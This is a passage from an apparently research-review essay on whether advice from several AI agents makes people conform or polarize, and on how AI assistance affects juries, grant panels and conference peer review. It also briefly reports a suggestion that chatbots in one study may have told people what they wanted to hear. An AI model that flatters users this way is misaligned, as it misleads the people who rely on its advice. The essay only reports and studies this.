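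An agent's later actions would be better evidence of what it believes. After an agent has said "Italy", an experimenter could privately ask it which country's archives to search for Curie's birth record. If it chose Poland, and its activations still contained Warsaw, there would be good reason to think its agreement had been insincere. If it chose Italy, it would be acting on the majority's answer even though conforming no longer served a social purpose.

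## People advised by several AIs

A person who consults several AIs can respond to their arguments, to the number of them that agree, or to both. An experiment on such advice tests group polarization only if the AIs start out on the person's side, because polarization means moving further in the direction she already favoured. If they start out against her and she moves towards them, she has conformed or accepted their arguments. Keeping the arguments the same while varying how many AIs agree helps separate these two influences, because a larger majority usually gives more reasons.

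### The same arguments from more speakers

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) met both conditions. In the study, 94 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents, which took the person's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. The researchers wrote the arguments in advance. A single agent gave all of them, while three or five agents took turns giving the same ones. GPT-4 added only short replies to what the person had said. Because the arguments were the same, persuasive arguments theory predicts about the same shift in opinion for any number of agents. If people respond to agreement among the agents, the shift should grow with the number of agents.

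Participants rated their views from 1 to 6, so neutral was 3.5. When the agents agreed with them, their ratings moved away from neutral by an average of 0.25 with one agent, 0.13 with three and 0.58 with five. The shifts with three and five agents differed reliably from each other, but neither differed reliably from the shift with one. If the shift simply grew with the number of agents agreeing, the result for three would have fallen between the other two.

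The measure is also a problem because it counts movement away from the neutral point, 3.5, in either direction. Someone who moves from 4 to 2 has changed sides, but she counts as more polarized because she is now 1.5 points from neutral instead of 0.5. Song and colleagues also measured how far people moved towards the agents' side. The two measures are identical for anyone who stays on her own side of neutral when the agents agree with her. The second measure fits the definition of group polarization better, and the number of agents made no reliable difference to it (p = 0.54). The positive result on the first measure may come partly from people who crossed the midpoint, or from testing the two measures with different statistical tests.

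The evidence for conformity is stronger. When people disagreed with the agents, three agents moved their opinions an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' side, while one agent giving the same arguments moved them 0.16 points away from it. This difference was reliable, and the arguments can't explain it. But five agents were not reliably more persuasive than one.

People who talked with five agents felt more pressure to agree than people who talked with one (3.8 against 3.1 on one topic and 3.7 against 2.9 on the other, out of 7). They did not report more informational influence. The researchers suggest that people treat the same view from several AIs as repetition because they assume the AIs all draw on the same data. That would be sensible, but the questions may not have measured informational influence well. One asked only whether the agents' opinion had influenced the participant's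 decision, which could be true for any reason.

Two details of the experiment could also have raised the reported pressure. A host agent told participants when the other agents all agreed, and one participant wrote that this "made me feel like an outsider". The five-agent group was also younger, averaging 32 years old compared with 38 or 39 in the other groups, and its younger members tended to report more pressure.

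### Unanimous and divided advice

Many decisions have a correct answer, so researchers can check whether agreement among AIs helps. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people make one of three kinds of prediction: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. Each person judged 50 cases. For each case, they gave an answer and their confidence in it, read the AI advice, and then answered again.

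The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that sort cases by features such as age and education. Each tree was right in 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of a tree's prediction based on the features that had most affected it. In the main study, 260 people received advice from one, three or five trees.

People were right about 64% of the time before they saw any advice. On the income task, final accuracy was 73.7% for people advised by three AIs and 70.6% for those advised by one. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three AIs and 64% with one. The number of AIs made no reliable difference on the reoffending task, and five AIs were not reliably better than one on any task. If the AIs' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But the AIs were decision trees that had learned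 from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many errors, and people did not always follow the majority.

The number of AIs also had little effect on how often people followed the advice, but agreement among the AIs had a large effect. The table shows how often people advised by three AIs gave up an initial answer that the majority of the AIs disagreed with.

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
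|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Unanimous and wrong | 79% | 58% | 68% |
| Divided, majority right | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| Divided, majority wrong | 40% | 25% | 35% |

People changed their answers much more often when the AIs were unanimous, but they hardly distinguished good advice from bad. When a unanimous panel disagreed with them on the reoffending and dating tasks, they gave up correct answers slightly more often than wrong ones. The percentages are averages over participants, some of whom had few cases of a given kind, so small differences mean little. Unanimous panels are right more often than divided ones, so unanimity can still help, but people gained from it mostly by deferring.

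People's confidence also rose when the AIs agreed and fell when they disagreed. On a scale from 0 to 6, unanimous advice from three AIs raised confidence from 3.90 to 4.41 on the income task, and divided advice lowered it from 3.47 to 3.26. The other tasks gave similar results, with rises of 0.40 and falls of about 0.2. The initial figures for income differ because people were already surer about the cases on which the AIs would agree, which were probably easier. Agreement depended on the case and was not assigned by the experimenters.

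The switching results test conformity rather than polarization, since they come only from cases where the majority disagreed with the person. The confidence figures don't test polarization either, because they combine those cases with ones where the AIs agreed with the person from the start. A yes-or-no answer can't become more extreme, but a rise in confidence among people whose initial answers the panel shared would be a comparable effect. The arguments also varied with the panel's level of agreement, since a unanimous panel of three gave three explanations for one answer, while a divided panel gave two for it and one against.

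Tsuchiya and Baba argue that people treated agreement as a sign of correctness, contrary to what Song and colleagues concluded. Participants reported little pressure (an average of 1.1 to 1.6 on the 0 to 6 scale), and some wrote that they had followed the majority because it seemed more likely to be right. A follow-up study with 88 more people supports this. In it, the three AIs had names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone, which should have increased switching if people mainly wanted the advisers' approval. The switching rate was 63% with these changes and 64% without them on income, 41% and 40% on reoffending, and 52% and 45% on dating, and none of these differences was reliable. The two studies' different questions may explain their conflicting results, since Kaplan and Miller found that people rely more on information when a question has a correct answer.

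### One dissenting AI

Panels of five AIs allow a comparison between one dissenter and a nearly even split. Each cell below gives the results for income, reoffending and dating, in that order.

| Split among the five AIs | Switched to the majority's answer | Change in confidence | Right in the end, after first disagreeing with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 88%, 67%, 65% | +0.43, +0.34, +0.49 | 56%, 67%, 62% |
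| 4 to 1 | 74%, 38%, 42% | +0.22, +0.01, +0.15 | 75%, 37%, 49% |
| 3 to 2 | 30%, 21%, 28% | -0.62, -0.41, -0.14 | 56%, 45%, 38% |

A single dissenter reliably reduced switching on the reoffending and dating tasks, and confidence no longer rose reliably on any task. But the dissenter did not reliably make people more accurate when they had first disagreed with the majority. On the reoffending task they became less accurate, because they more often rejected a majority that was right. Across all cases with one dissenter, people's answers still improved after they read the advice, but they did not improve when the AIs split 3 to 2.

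The odds calculation used earlier for three reviewers shows how much a dissenter should matter. If the AIs were independent and each right 70% of the time, agreement among all five would multiply the odds that their answer is right by (7/3)^5, or about 69. With one dissenter, the factor would be (7/3)^3, or about 12.7, which is still strong evidence. With a 3 to 2 split, it would be 7/3, the same as for one AI. Yet people switched less often for a 3 to 2 majority than for a single AI, which persuaded them 54%, 33% and 43% of the time. A split seems to have made them distrust the panel. That may have been partly right, because the AIs tend to split on hard cases, where each is probably right less than 70% of the time.

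The dissenting AI also gave a reason, so its effect may come from the argument, the break in unanimity, or both. Comparing dissenters that give a reason with dissenters that give only an answer would separate the two causes.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, compared opposition and support directly. They had 127 people discuss one factual statement (such as whether koalas belong to the bear family) and one value statement (such as whether customers must always tip) with three GPT-4o agents. In one group, all three agents opposed the person throughout. In another, two agents supported the person and one opposed them. In a third, two agents supported the person at first, but one switched to opposing them in the third round and the other in the fourth.

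Participants rated their opinion from -50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100, before the discussion and after each of its four rounds. The table gives average changes from the starting ratings over the four rounds, calculated from the coefficients of the published statistical models. "Distance" is the size of the change, regardless of direction. "Net" is positive if people moved further in the direction they already favoured and negative if they moved towards the other side.

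| | All three opposed | Two supported, one opposed | Supporters changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts: distance | 31 | 24 | 18 |
| Facts: net | -12 | -13 | -3 |
| Facts: confidence | +16 | +10 | +20 |
| Values: distance | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Values: net | -4 | +2 | +5 |
| Values: confidence | +5 | +8 | +9 |

On factual questions, people's opinions moved furthest when all three agents opposed them. In every round, the shift was reliably larger than in the group whose supporting agents changed sides. In the last two rounds, it was also reliably larger than in the group with one opposing agent. On value questions, the agents' positions did not affect how far opinions moved.

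Distance is a poor measure of conformity, though, because some people moved away from the agents. In the group with three opponents, a distance of 31 and a net change of -12 imply that movement towards the agents averaged about 22 points per person and movement away from them about 10. So nearly a third of the movement strengthened the person's original view. The net changes did not differ reliably between groups on either kind of question.

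Even fairly large differences in the table may be due to chance. Two of the groups had identical conditions for the first two rounds, before anyone changed sides, yet their net changes on factual questions differ by 10 points. The differences between groups hardly varied from round to round. One group may have happened to start with more wrong answers.

The group with three opponents tests conformity. The group with two supporters comes closer to testing polarization, because the person is in a three-to-one majority. Its average shift of +2 on value questions is too small to distinguish from zero, but the number of people whose views grew stronger suggests a larger effect. In Lee and Lee (2026), *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, a shorter paper on the same experiment, 18 of the 43 people with two steady supporters moved further in their original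 direction on value questions, as did 18 of the 43 whose supporters changed sides and 7 of the 41 who faced three opponents. On factual questions, the numbers were 6, 8 and 7, in the same order. However, no group discussed the question with three supporters or without agents, so support may have strengthened people's views or opposition may have weakened them.

The arguments also differed between groups, because GPT-4o wrote them during the discussion. On factual questions, a participant who started with the wrong answer had at least one opponent defending the correct answer, which is easier to support with good arguments. This could explain why opinions moved more on facts than on values, and why a lone opponent could be persuasive.

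Confidence rose in every group, even among people whom all the agents opposed. On factual questions, people with three opponents had gained more confidence by the middle rounds than people with one. By the last round, people whose supporters changed sides had also gained more than people with one opponent. Lee and Lee suggest that people experience growing agreement as accumulating evidence.

Some of the rise may come from discussion itself. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025), people discussed five policy questions with one human or one chatbot, and their confidence rose in both cases. It rose about as much for answers they changed as for answers they kept. The chatbot's positions were random, so it agreed with some participants and disagreed with others. People changed their answers more often after initial disagreement, but the paper does not report confidence separately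 for people whose partner initially agreed with them. That figure would have been a useful baseline for polarization with several AIs.

### Agreement that looks coordinated

Adding more agents may make them less persuasive if people feel pressured. Reactance is resistance to persuasion that someone perceives as a threat to her freedom to choose. Song and colleagues suggest that reactance explains why three opposing agents were reliably more persuasive than one but five were not. One participant compared the five agents to a high school clique. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and they do not report a reliable difference in persuasion between three and five agents.

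Participants' comments in Lee and Lee's experiment show that when the agents sounded repetitive, scripted or unresponsive, people often inferred that they were coordinating, and some held their own view more firmly as a result. Others dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and thought the lone dissenter more independent. When supporting agents changed sides without explaining why, some people gained confidence in the new majority, while others suspected that someone had arranged the change.

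Reactance isn't needed to explain some of these responses. A person who discounts agreement that looks copied should stay near her original position, while reactance should move her further from the agents than she started. Some of Lee and Lee's participants did move further away, but a person may also do this because she has checked a claim and found it wrong, or thought of a better argument for her own side. In Song and colleagues' experiment, people moved slightly away from even a single opposing agent.

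Neither experiment varied how coordinated the agents seemed. An experimenter could show everyone the same messages but tell some people that all the agents run on one model and others that they come from different developers. The first group should keep its original opinions if people discount agents that seem coordinated, and should move away from the agents' position if the messages provoke reactance.

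### Groups that mix people and agents

In the experiments so far, one person faced a panel of AIs. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead put people and agents in groups of 24 and varied the number of agents. In each of 40 rounds, members met in random pairs and described the same abstract shape. They then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. Nobody knew whether their partner was a person or an agent.

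By the last round, descriptions in the all-human group had an average similarity of 0.70, where 1 means identical in meaning. The average was 0.75 in the group with 3 agents, 0.53 with 8, 0.59 with 12 and 0.73 with 18. Descriptions were most alike when either people or agents made up a large majority of the group. With 8 or more agents, people moved towards the agents' initial descriptions more than the agents moved towards the people's. The group with 3 agents tended to describe the shape as something like a sitting rabbit, while the group with 18 listed triangles and squares.

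The agents were copies of one model and began with similar descriptions, while the people's varied more. The agents also changed their wording less in the early rounds. A person who meets a different partner each time therefore hears similar wording from every agent and can easily raise her score by copying it. People can converge on the most common wording this way without anyone giving a reason for it.

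People were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it, but more willing if it was close to what the whole group was writing. In the group with 18 agents, people preferred descriptions from partners they took to be AIs, but agreed less with the group's final description than people in the group with 3 agents did. This resembles public compliance, although the group with 18 agents included only six people.

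Members had no initial opinion for the agents to support or oppose, and they exchanged no arguments, so the experiment tests neither polarization nor conformity to an opposing view. The exact proportions also deserve caution because the published numbers of people and agents correspond to one group for each proportion. Members of a group influence each other, so the results for 24 members are not 24 independent observations. When Chen and colleagues repeated the condition with 8 agents using a smaller model, similarity was 0.73 instead of 0.53. The difference may be due to the model or to chance variation between groups.

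### One AI compared with deliberation among people

Talking with an AI can also replace talking with other people. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared the two using 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls. In such a poll, a representative sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses the proposals in small groups and questions experts, and the organizers record opinions before and after. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each person one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed some of the proposals with the model, and the rest talked with it about travel.

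After people discussed the proposals with an AI, their average opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls. Conversations about travel produced no such pattern, so discussing the proposals seems to have mattered. But the spread of opinions, measured as the standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 10, fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the AI discussions. The rise was not reliably larger than among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.07), so the discussions may not have caused it. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the AI discussions (+0.03).

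The spread of opinions can grow without group polarization. If one person moves from 3 to 2 after talking with an AI and another moves from 7 to 8, the spread has grown but the average is still 5. Each person has become more extreme in her own direction, as she might have in a like-minded group. In a deliberative poll, the two could meet and hear each other's reasons, and in Vinokur and Burnstein's experiments such exchanges brought opposing subgroups closer together.

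Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this. They also didn't assign the models a side to argue, so the results can't show whether people became more extreme when the model initially agreed with them. The arguments also varied, because each conversation was different and the polls supplied briefing material and experts. A closer comparison would give everyone the same written arguments and have some people talk with an AI that shares their view, some with one that doesn't, and some with each other.

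## Review panels in practice, with and without AI

Members of juries, grant panels and conference committees usually hear each other's positions and reasons together, so studies of these groups seldom separate the effect of persuasive arguments from that of perceived consensus. The studies can still show whether group polarization occurs when people review a realistic case, as long as someone recorded the members' opinions before they talked.

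### Juries and like-minded citizens

In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) ran more than 500 mock juries of about six people each, with over 3,000 jury-eligible participants in total. The cases involved punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensation. Jurors judged a case alone and then deliberated.

When jurors rated how severely to punish the defendant, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones. This is group polarization, and it passes the reversal test because lenient and severe juries moved in opposite directions. When jurors named a sum of money, the jury's award was systematically higher than the median of its members' initial figures. Schkade and colleagues call this a "severity shift" and attribute it to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for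 a lower one. This explanation is also based on arguments, but unlike group polarization, it predicts a shift towards larger sums whichever way a jury leans.

Some of the severity shift could also come from averaging. If six jurors favour awards of $100,000, $200,000, $300,000, $500,000, $1 million and $10 million, the median is $400,000 but the mean is about $2 million. A jury that awarded the mean would end up far above the median even if no one had made a good argument.

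For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together 63 citizens of two Colorado cities: Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Groups from each city discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

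This result also passes the reversal test, but it is harder to say which theory explains it. Persuasive arguments theory predicts little movement on familiar controversies like these, so the result somewhat favours social comparison or corroboration. But nobody controlled what the members told each other, and even someone who had followed a controversy for years may have heard a new fact or example.

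### Grant panels that agree with themselves

Expert reviewers behaved differently. For *'Your comments are meaner than your score'* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues recruited 42 scientists who had reviewed for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and put them in four panels to judge a shared pool of 25 real cancer-research applications. Three members of a panel read each application and scored it from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel then discussed each application in the better-scoring half for about 15 minutes, and its three reviewers scored it again. All four panels discussed the applications that the researchers called Foster and Henry.

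| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 10 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Average gap between an application's highest and lowest reviewer, before | 1.91 | 1.91 | 2.09 | 1.75 |
| The same gap, after | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.09 | 0.88 |
| Foster, average of three reviewers, before | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Foster, after | 4.0 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Henry, average of three reviewers, before | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
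| Henry, after | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 |

Reviewers in every panel converged during discussion, but the panels did not move closer to each other and may have moved further apart. On the twelve applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between panels grew from 0.71 to 1.31 points (p = 0.051). A second measure, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, put agreement between panels on discussed applications close to chance both before discussion (-0.01) and after (0.10). Comparing the 0.10 with the overall starting figure of 0.23 would be misleading, because the 0.23 includes applications that panels never discussed.

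Pier and colleagues did not test for polarization, but their published scores allow a rough test. In all 41 panel discussions, the three reviewers' preliminary average was 3.3 or lower, well on the favourable side of the scale's midpoint, 5. Polarization should therefore have improved the scores, but the average worsened in 26 discussions, stayed the same in 11 and improved in only 4. The overall average moved from 2.67 to 3.19, which is towards neutral whether reviewers treated 5 or the typical preliminary score, about 3.5, as their neutral point.

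This does not rule out polarization in grant panels. Because panels discussed only the applications with the best preliminary scores, they often discussed ones whose reviewers had been unusually generous and had room to become stricter. Discussion may also make reviewers harsher in general, since a member who notices a flaw in an application can easily point it out to the others. This general shift could hide polarization, and a reversal test would need panels to discuss weak applications as well.

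Videos of the meetings suggest that each panel settled on its own standard partly because reviewers often talked about what a score should mean, as in the remark that gave the paper its title. In one discussion, all three reviewers had announced a final score of 4. The chair said this was a very good score given the serious concerns they had raised, another member agreed, and all three reviewers moved to 5. The chair added no new fact about the application, so the reviewers changed either their view of what a 4 meant or their willingness to defend it. Reviewers changed their scores more often in panels where members challenged each other's scores more, but with only four panels this correlation means little.

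The procedure also encourages agreement. The three reviewers announce their final scores aloud. The other members then score privately, but anyone who goes outside the reviewers' range is expected to say so. Some of the agreement in the final scores may therefore be public compliance.

Discussion seems to change fewer real funding decisions than these shifts might suggest. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites some studies estimating that discussion moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* examined a European Union programme in which usually three experts score each proposal independently, then meet to agree on a score. It found that the independent scores were already close to the agreed one. It also cites earlier studies in which panel discussion reduced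 disagreement without making the final score more reliable.

More independent reviewers would make it more reliable. *Why do reviewers disagree?*, which draws on 134,000 reviews for four funders, estimates that an application would need between 8 and 15 of them to reach the usual standard for good reliability, 0.75. If one reviewer's score has reliability r, the average of k independent scores has reliability:

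kr / (1 + (k - 1)r)

At the funder with the least reliable single scores, the reliability of one reviewer's score (r) was 0.18. With three reviewers, reliability rises to about 0.40, and with fifteen, to about 0.77. The formula doesn't apply to scores given after a discussion, so three reviewers who reached agreement by talking can look much more reliable than they are.

A large test of polarization in real grant panels should be possible because the NIH keeps the necessary records. *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications* describes how three or more assigned reviewers submit scores before the meeting and the full panel votes after it. The other members give no preliminary scores, so the comparison would cover only the assigned reviewers.

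### AI help for one reviewer

A review panel can use AI in three ways. AI can help one reviewer form or write an opinion, it can serve as an extra reviewer, or several models can deliberate before people see their joint result. In all three, the final scores alone can't show whether the panel polarized. Suppose three reviewers all end at 8 on a scale from 1 to 10. They may have started at 8 and not moved. If they started at 6, 8 and 10, they converged, and if they started at 6, 6 and 7, they polarized.

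AI help for individual reviewers is already common. At least 15.8% of the reviews for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, were AI-assisted. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) found that these reviews gave higher scores than human reviews of the same papers. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) estimates that the difference is about 0.14 points and raises a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1%.

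Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, examined more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences. They used each text's vocabulary to estimate how much of it a model had written, and counted the text as AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than other reviews did, by 0.25 points for human-written papers and 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers.

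Paper quality explained this apparent favouritism towards AI-assisted papers. AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak. When the researchers had a model write entire reviews, its ratings were so bunched together that they hardly distinguished good papers from bad ones. Reviewers who used a model as an aid were much less prone to this.

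Leniency towards weak papers moves their scores up towards the middle, which is the opposite of polarization. But it is probably not a group effect, since it can arise while a reviewer is still working alone. Sharma and colleagues' data can't confirm this, because OpenReview, the website that these conferences use, overwrites the initial ratings after authors have replied. The data include only final scores, which reviewers could change after reading each other's reviews. Sharma and colleagues cite work by Kargaran and colleagues in which 75% to 81% of reviews stayed unchanged and reviewers' influence on each other tended towards consensus. That suggests some convergence, which can occur with or without polarization.

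Reviewers who use AI separately may also lose some of their independence. In the latest edition of ICLR that Sharma and colleagues covered, about 27% of reviews counted as AI-assisted. If each of a paper's four reviewers independently had a 27% chance of using AI, about 29% of papers would have at least two AI-assisted reviews. If those reviewers asked similar models what was wrong with the paper, they might raise the same objection, and an area chair (the senior reviewer who recommends a decision) could mistake it for two separate findings. No independence would be lost if the models only improved the reviewers' wording, but the detection method can't distinguish these two uses.

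AI can also affect the decision without changing any reviewer's opinion. Given the same reviewer scores, area chairs who wrote their summaries with AI assistance recommended acceptance more often than other chairs. Summaries written entirely by a model were harsher, so the chairs were apparently not just passing on the model's verdict.

### A randomized trial of feedback to reviewers

These comparisons are observational, and reviewers who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, avoided this problem by randomly selecting about half of the nearly 45,000 reviews at ICLR 2025 to receive AI feedback. Reviewers received the feedback privately about an hour after submitting a review. It included requests to make vague comments more specific, pointers to parts of the paper that might answer a reviewer's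 question, and warnings about unprofessional remarks.

| | No feedback | Selected for feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews updated | 9.4% | 26.6% |
| At least one score changed before authors replied | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| At least one score changed after authors replied | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The 26.6% covers only reviews that received feedback, and the acceptance figures compare papers with no selected reviews to papers with at least one. Feedback clearly led reviewers to rewrite their comments, but it had little effect on their scores. Neither the average change in score nor the acceptance rate differed reliably between the two groups.

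Neither main theory of group polarization predicts a large shift in this trial. The researchers designed the system to improve a reviewer's existing points, not to suggest new ones, so it gave reviewers few new arguments. It also had no access to the scores and didn't recommend a decision, so reviewers had no position from it to compare with their own. The trial shows that AI can take part in reviewing without moving opinions much, but it doesn't show what would happen if the AI argued for rejection.

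An average change near zero could hide polarization if shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. Thakkar and colleagues have the best record of opinions from any of these AI trials, with scores from before the feedback, after it, and again after the authors' replies. Splitting the reviews by initial leaning would show whether favourable scores rose and unfavourable ones fell. They report only the average change, so their results do not yet show whether opinions polarized.

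AI help might also change how sure reviewers are. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which using ChatGPT made reviewers more confident but saved them no time overall, because they spent so much effort checking its output. ICLR reviewers rate their own confidence, so a trial could record changes in both confidence and score.

### AI as an extra reviewer

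The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26) gave every paper in full review an additional AI-written review (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day. It examined each paper in five stages, covering argument, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. Reviewers and authors could see that these reviews came from an AI. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations.

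In the first phase, senior members used the AI review and at least two human reviews to decide which papers should go further. Papers that advanced received more human reviews, and their authors could reply to all the reviews, including the AI's. The committee then discussed the papers and made its decisions.

In a survey, 46.6% of committee members agreed that the AI had raised concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, while 21.3% disagreed. But only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not.

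This is consistent with persuasive arguments theory if the new points were unconvincing or unimportant. Respondents judged that AI reviews overemphasized minor issues more than human reviews did, and 49.4% of committee members agreed that the AI had missed points a human would probably have caught. But the system could also find serious problems. When Biswas and colleagues inserted 783 errors into published papers, the system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a model given a single prompt.

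The 13.8% is weak evidence about polarization because the survey was voluntary, people may not notice what influenced them, and respondents were not asked which way their evaluation had changed. For papers that passed the first phase, the survey also opened before the final discussion, so early answers would not reflect that discussion. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group, and the published results don't include reviewers' scores before and after they read the AI review.

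Leaving out the score removed one obvious source of perceived consensus, because nobody could count the AI as a vote for or against the paper. Some of that influence probably remained, since a reader who sees a long list of serious weaknesses can guess the AI's overall judgment, just as listeners in the old experiments could guess a speaker's position from her arguments.

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) built an AI tool to add arguments that nobody in the room was making. It listened to a discussion, invented people whom the decision would affect and generated their objections. They tried it with 19 students at an assembly on making their campus more sustainable. Most of the students probably agreed on that broad aim. One invented objector was a local business owner worried about costs, and two groups put questions about small businesses to a panel of experts.

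This suggests that an AI member can widen a like-minded group's argument pool. The students also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them after the assembly than before it. However, the surveys did not measure the students' positions on the policies, so they cannot be used to test for polarization. The students had also taken part in other discussions that day, and there was no comparison group.

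In 2026, two other conferences, STOC (theoretical computer science) and ICML (machine learning), offered authors AI feedback. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that 92.1% of participants found it helpful and 35.4% of theory-paper authors found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Such feedback can change the paper a panel reads, but the AI takes no part in the panel's discussion.

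### Several models before people see the result

In the AAAI and ICLR systems, several steps or models worked on a review before any person saw the result, but neither system used multi-agent debate. The ICLR system came closest. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 separately drafted feedback on a review, a third merged the drafts, a fourth removed wrong or trivial comments, and a fifth formatted the rest. The two drafting copies never saw each other's work, so neither could persuade the other or conform.

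Reviewers received a single list. They could not tell whether one or both copies had made a comment, or what the fourth copy had deleted. Combining drafts this way avoids the false impression that several advisers agree. That impression made people in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment much more likely to give up their own answers. But combining drafts also hides disagreement that a careful reviewer might want to see.

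*AiraXiv* (2026) describes a publishing platform with a panel of AI reviewers, whose combined scores correlated at 0.43 with human experts' decisions to accept or reject papers. If one accepted and one rejected paper were picked at random, the accepted one would have the higher combined score 78% of the time. The scores are therefore somewhat predictive of experts' decisions, but these results don't show whether AI reviewers would do better or worse if they discussed a paper instead of scoring it separately.

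*Judging with Many Minds*, a 2025 paper by Chiyu Ma and colleagues, compares two ways of using several models as judges. In one, the judges debate before they decide. In the other, they judge separately, and another model reads their judgments and gives a verdict. The researchers looked for known biases, such as preferring the first answer, the longer answer, or the answer most people supposedly prefer. Debate sharply increased these biases after the first round, and they stayed high in later rounds. Separate judging was more resistant to them.

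That is a reason for caution about letting models debate a paper before reviewers see the outcome. The verdict would look well tested but might be more biased than the models' separate opinions. The preference for a supposedly popular answer is also a direct effect of perceived consensus. But a growing bias towards long answers is a drift in one direction, and only a reversal test would show whether the judges also polarized. The comparison used benchmark questions with AI-written answers, not papers or grant applications, and no person had to act on the result.

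## Procedures for panels and oversight committees

A panel can control what its members see, when they see it and how it combines their answers. Each choice targets a possible cause of shifts in opinion, so changing only one also tests whether that cause matters.

| Procedure | Cause it targets | Expected effect if that cause matters | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private first judgments | Early agreement | Answers stay more varied | People may cling to what they wrote |
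| Hiding vote counts and identities | Perceived consensus and deference | Fewer switches to the majority's answer | Hides evidence about who is reliable |
| Reasons before positions | Perceived consensus | Members shift mainly where arguments are new | Members can guess the positions |
| Adding missing perspectives | A one-sided argument pool | Less movement in the favoured direction | Weak or invented objections |
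| Mixed models or evidence | Shared errors and repeated arguments | Discussion helps more than it does among copies | Weaker members can lower the result |
| Protected dissent | Wish for approval | Public and private answers match more often | Time spent on mistaken objections |
| Averaging several small groups | Accidents within one group | The average beats pooled individual answers | More discussions to run |

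### First judgments, vote counts and identities

In *POIROT* (2026), the agents of a failed team vote on which of them caused the failure, either independently or after reading every agent's self-assessment. On the TradingAgents benchmark, reading the self-assessments lowered the committee's accuracy by 49 percentage points for two of three models and by 13 for the third. Unanimous votes rose from none to 55% of cases for one of those two models and 43% for the other. Unanimity also rose on two other benchmarks, but accuracy changed by only -5.3 to +2.5 points.

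The large losses came partly from agents adding a popular suspect to their votes. When an agent read that most of its peers had flagged one analyst, it would name that analyst as well as the true culprit, so the analyst collected as much support as the culprit. With the third model, individual votes became slightly more accurate (35% exactly right, up from 31%) while the committee became less accurate. But the agents read whole self-assessments, so perceived consensus may not be the only cause.

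A panel that collects private judgments first can still discuss the question afterwards, and it will have a record of what members thought before they influenced each other. The drawbacks are probably small, although people who have written down an answer may be reluctant to change it.

Hiding identities can help too. In *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025), making responses anonymous reduced both the rate at which debate turned right answers into wrong ones and the rate at which it corrected wrong answers, but it reduced the first rate more. However, identities can be useful evidence, since they may come with a track record and they show which responses come from the same model. A committee that hides names should still tell members which responses share a model, so that they don't count three copies as three sources.

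Blocking peer influence more broadly also blocks corrections. Hao and colleagues predicted which GPT-4o agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and gave the top 20% a prompt that encouraged independence. Switches from right to wrong fell by 1.4 percentage points, but switches from wrong to right fell by 2.1. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. The same kind of prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points when the researchers used the answer key to select agents that were initially right and at high risk of switching. A real panel can't select agents this way because it has no answer key.

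### Reasons first and missing perspectives

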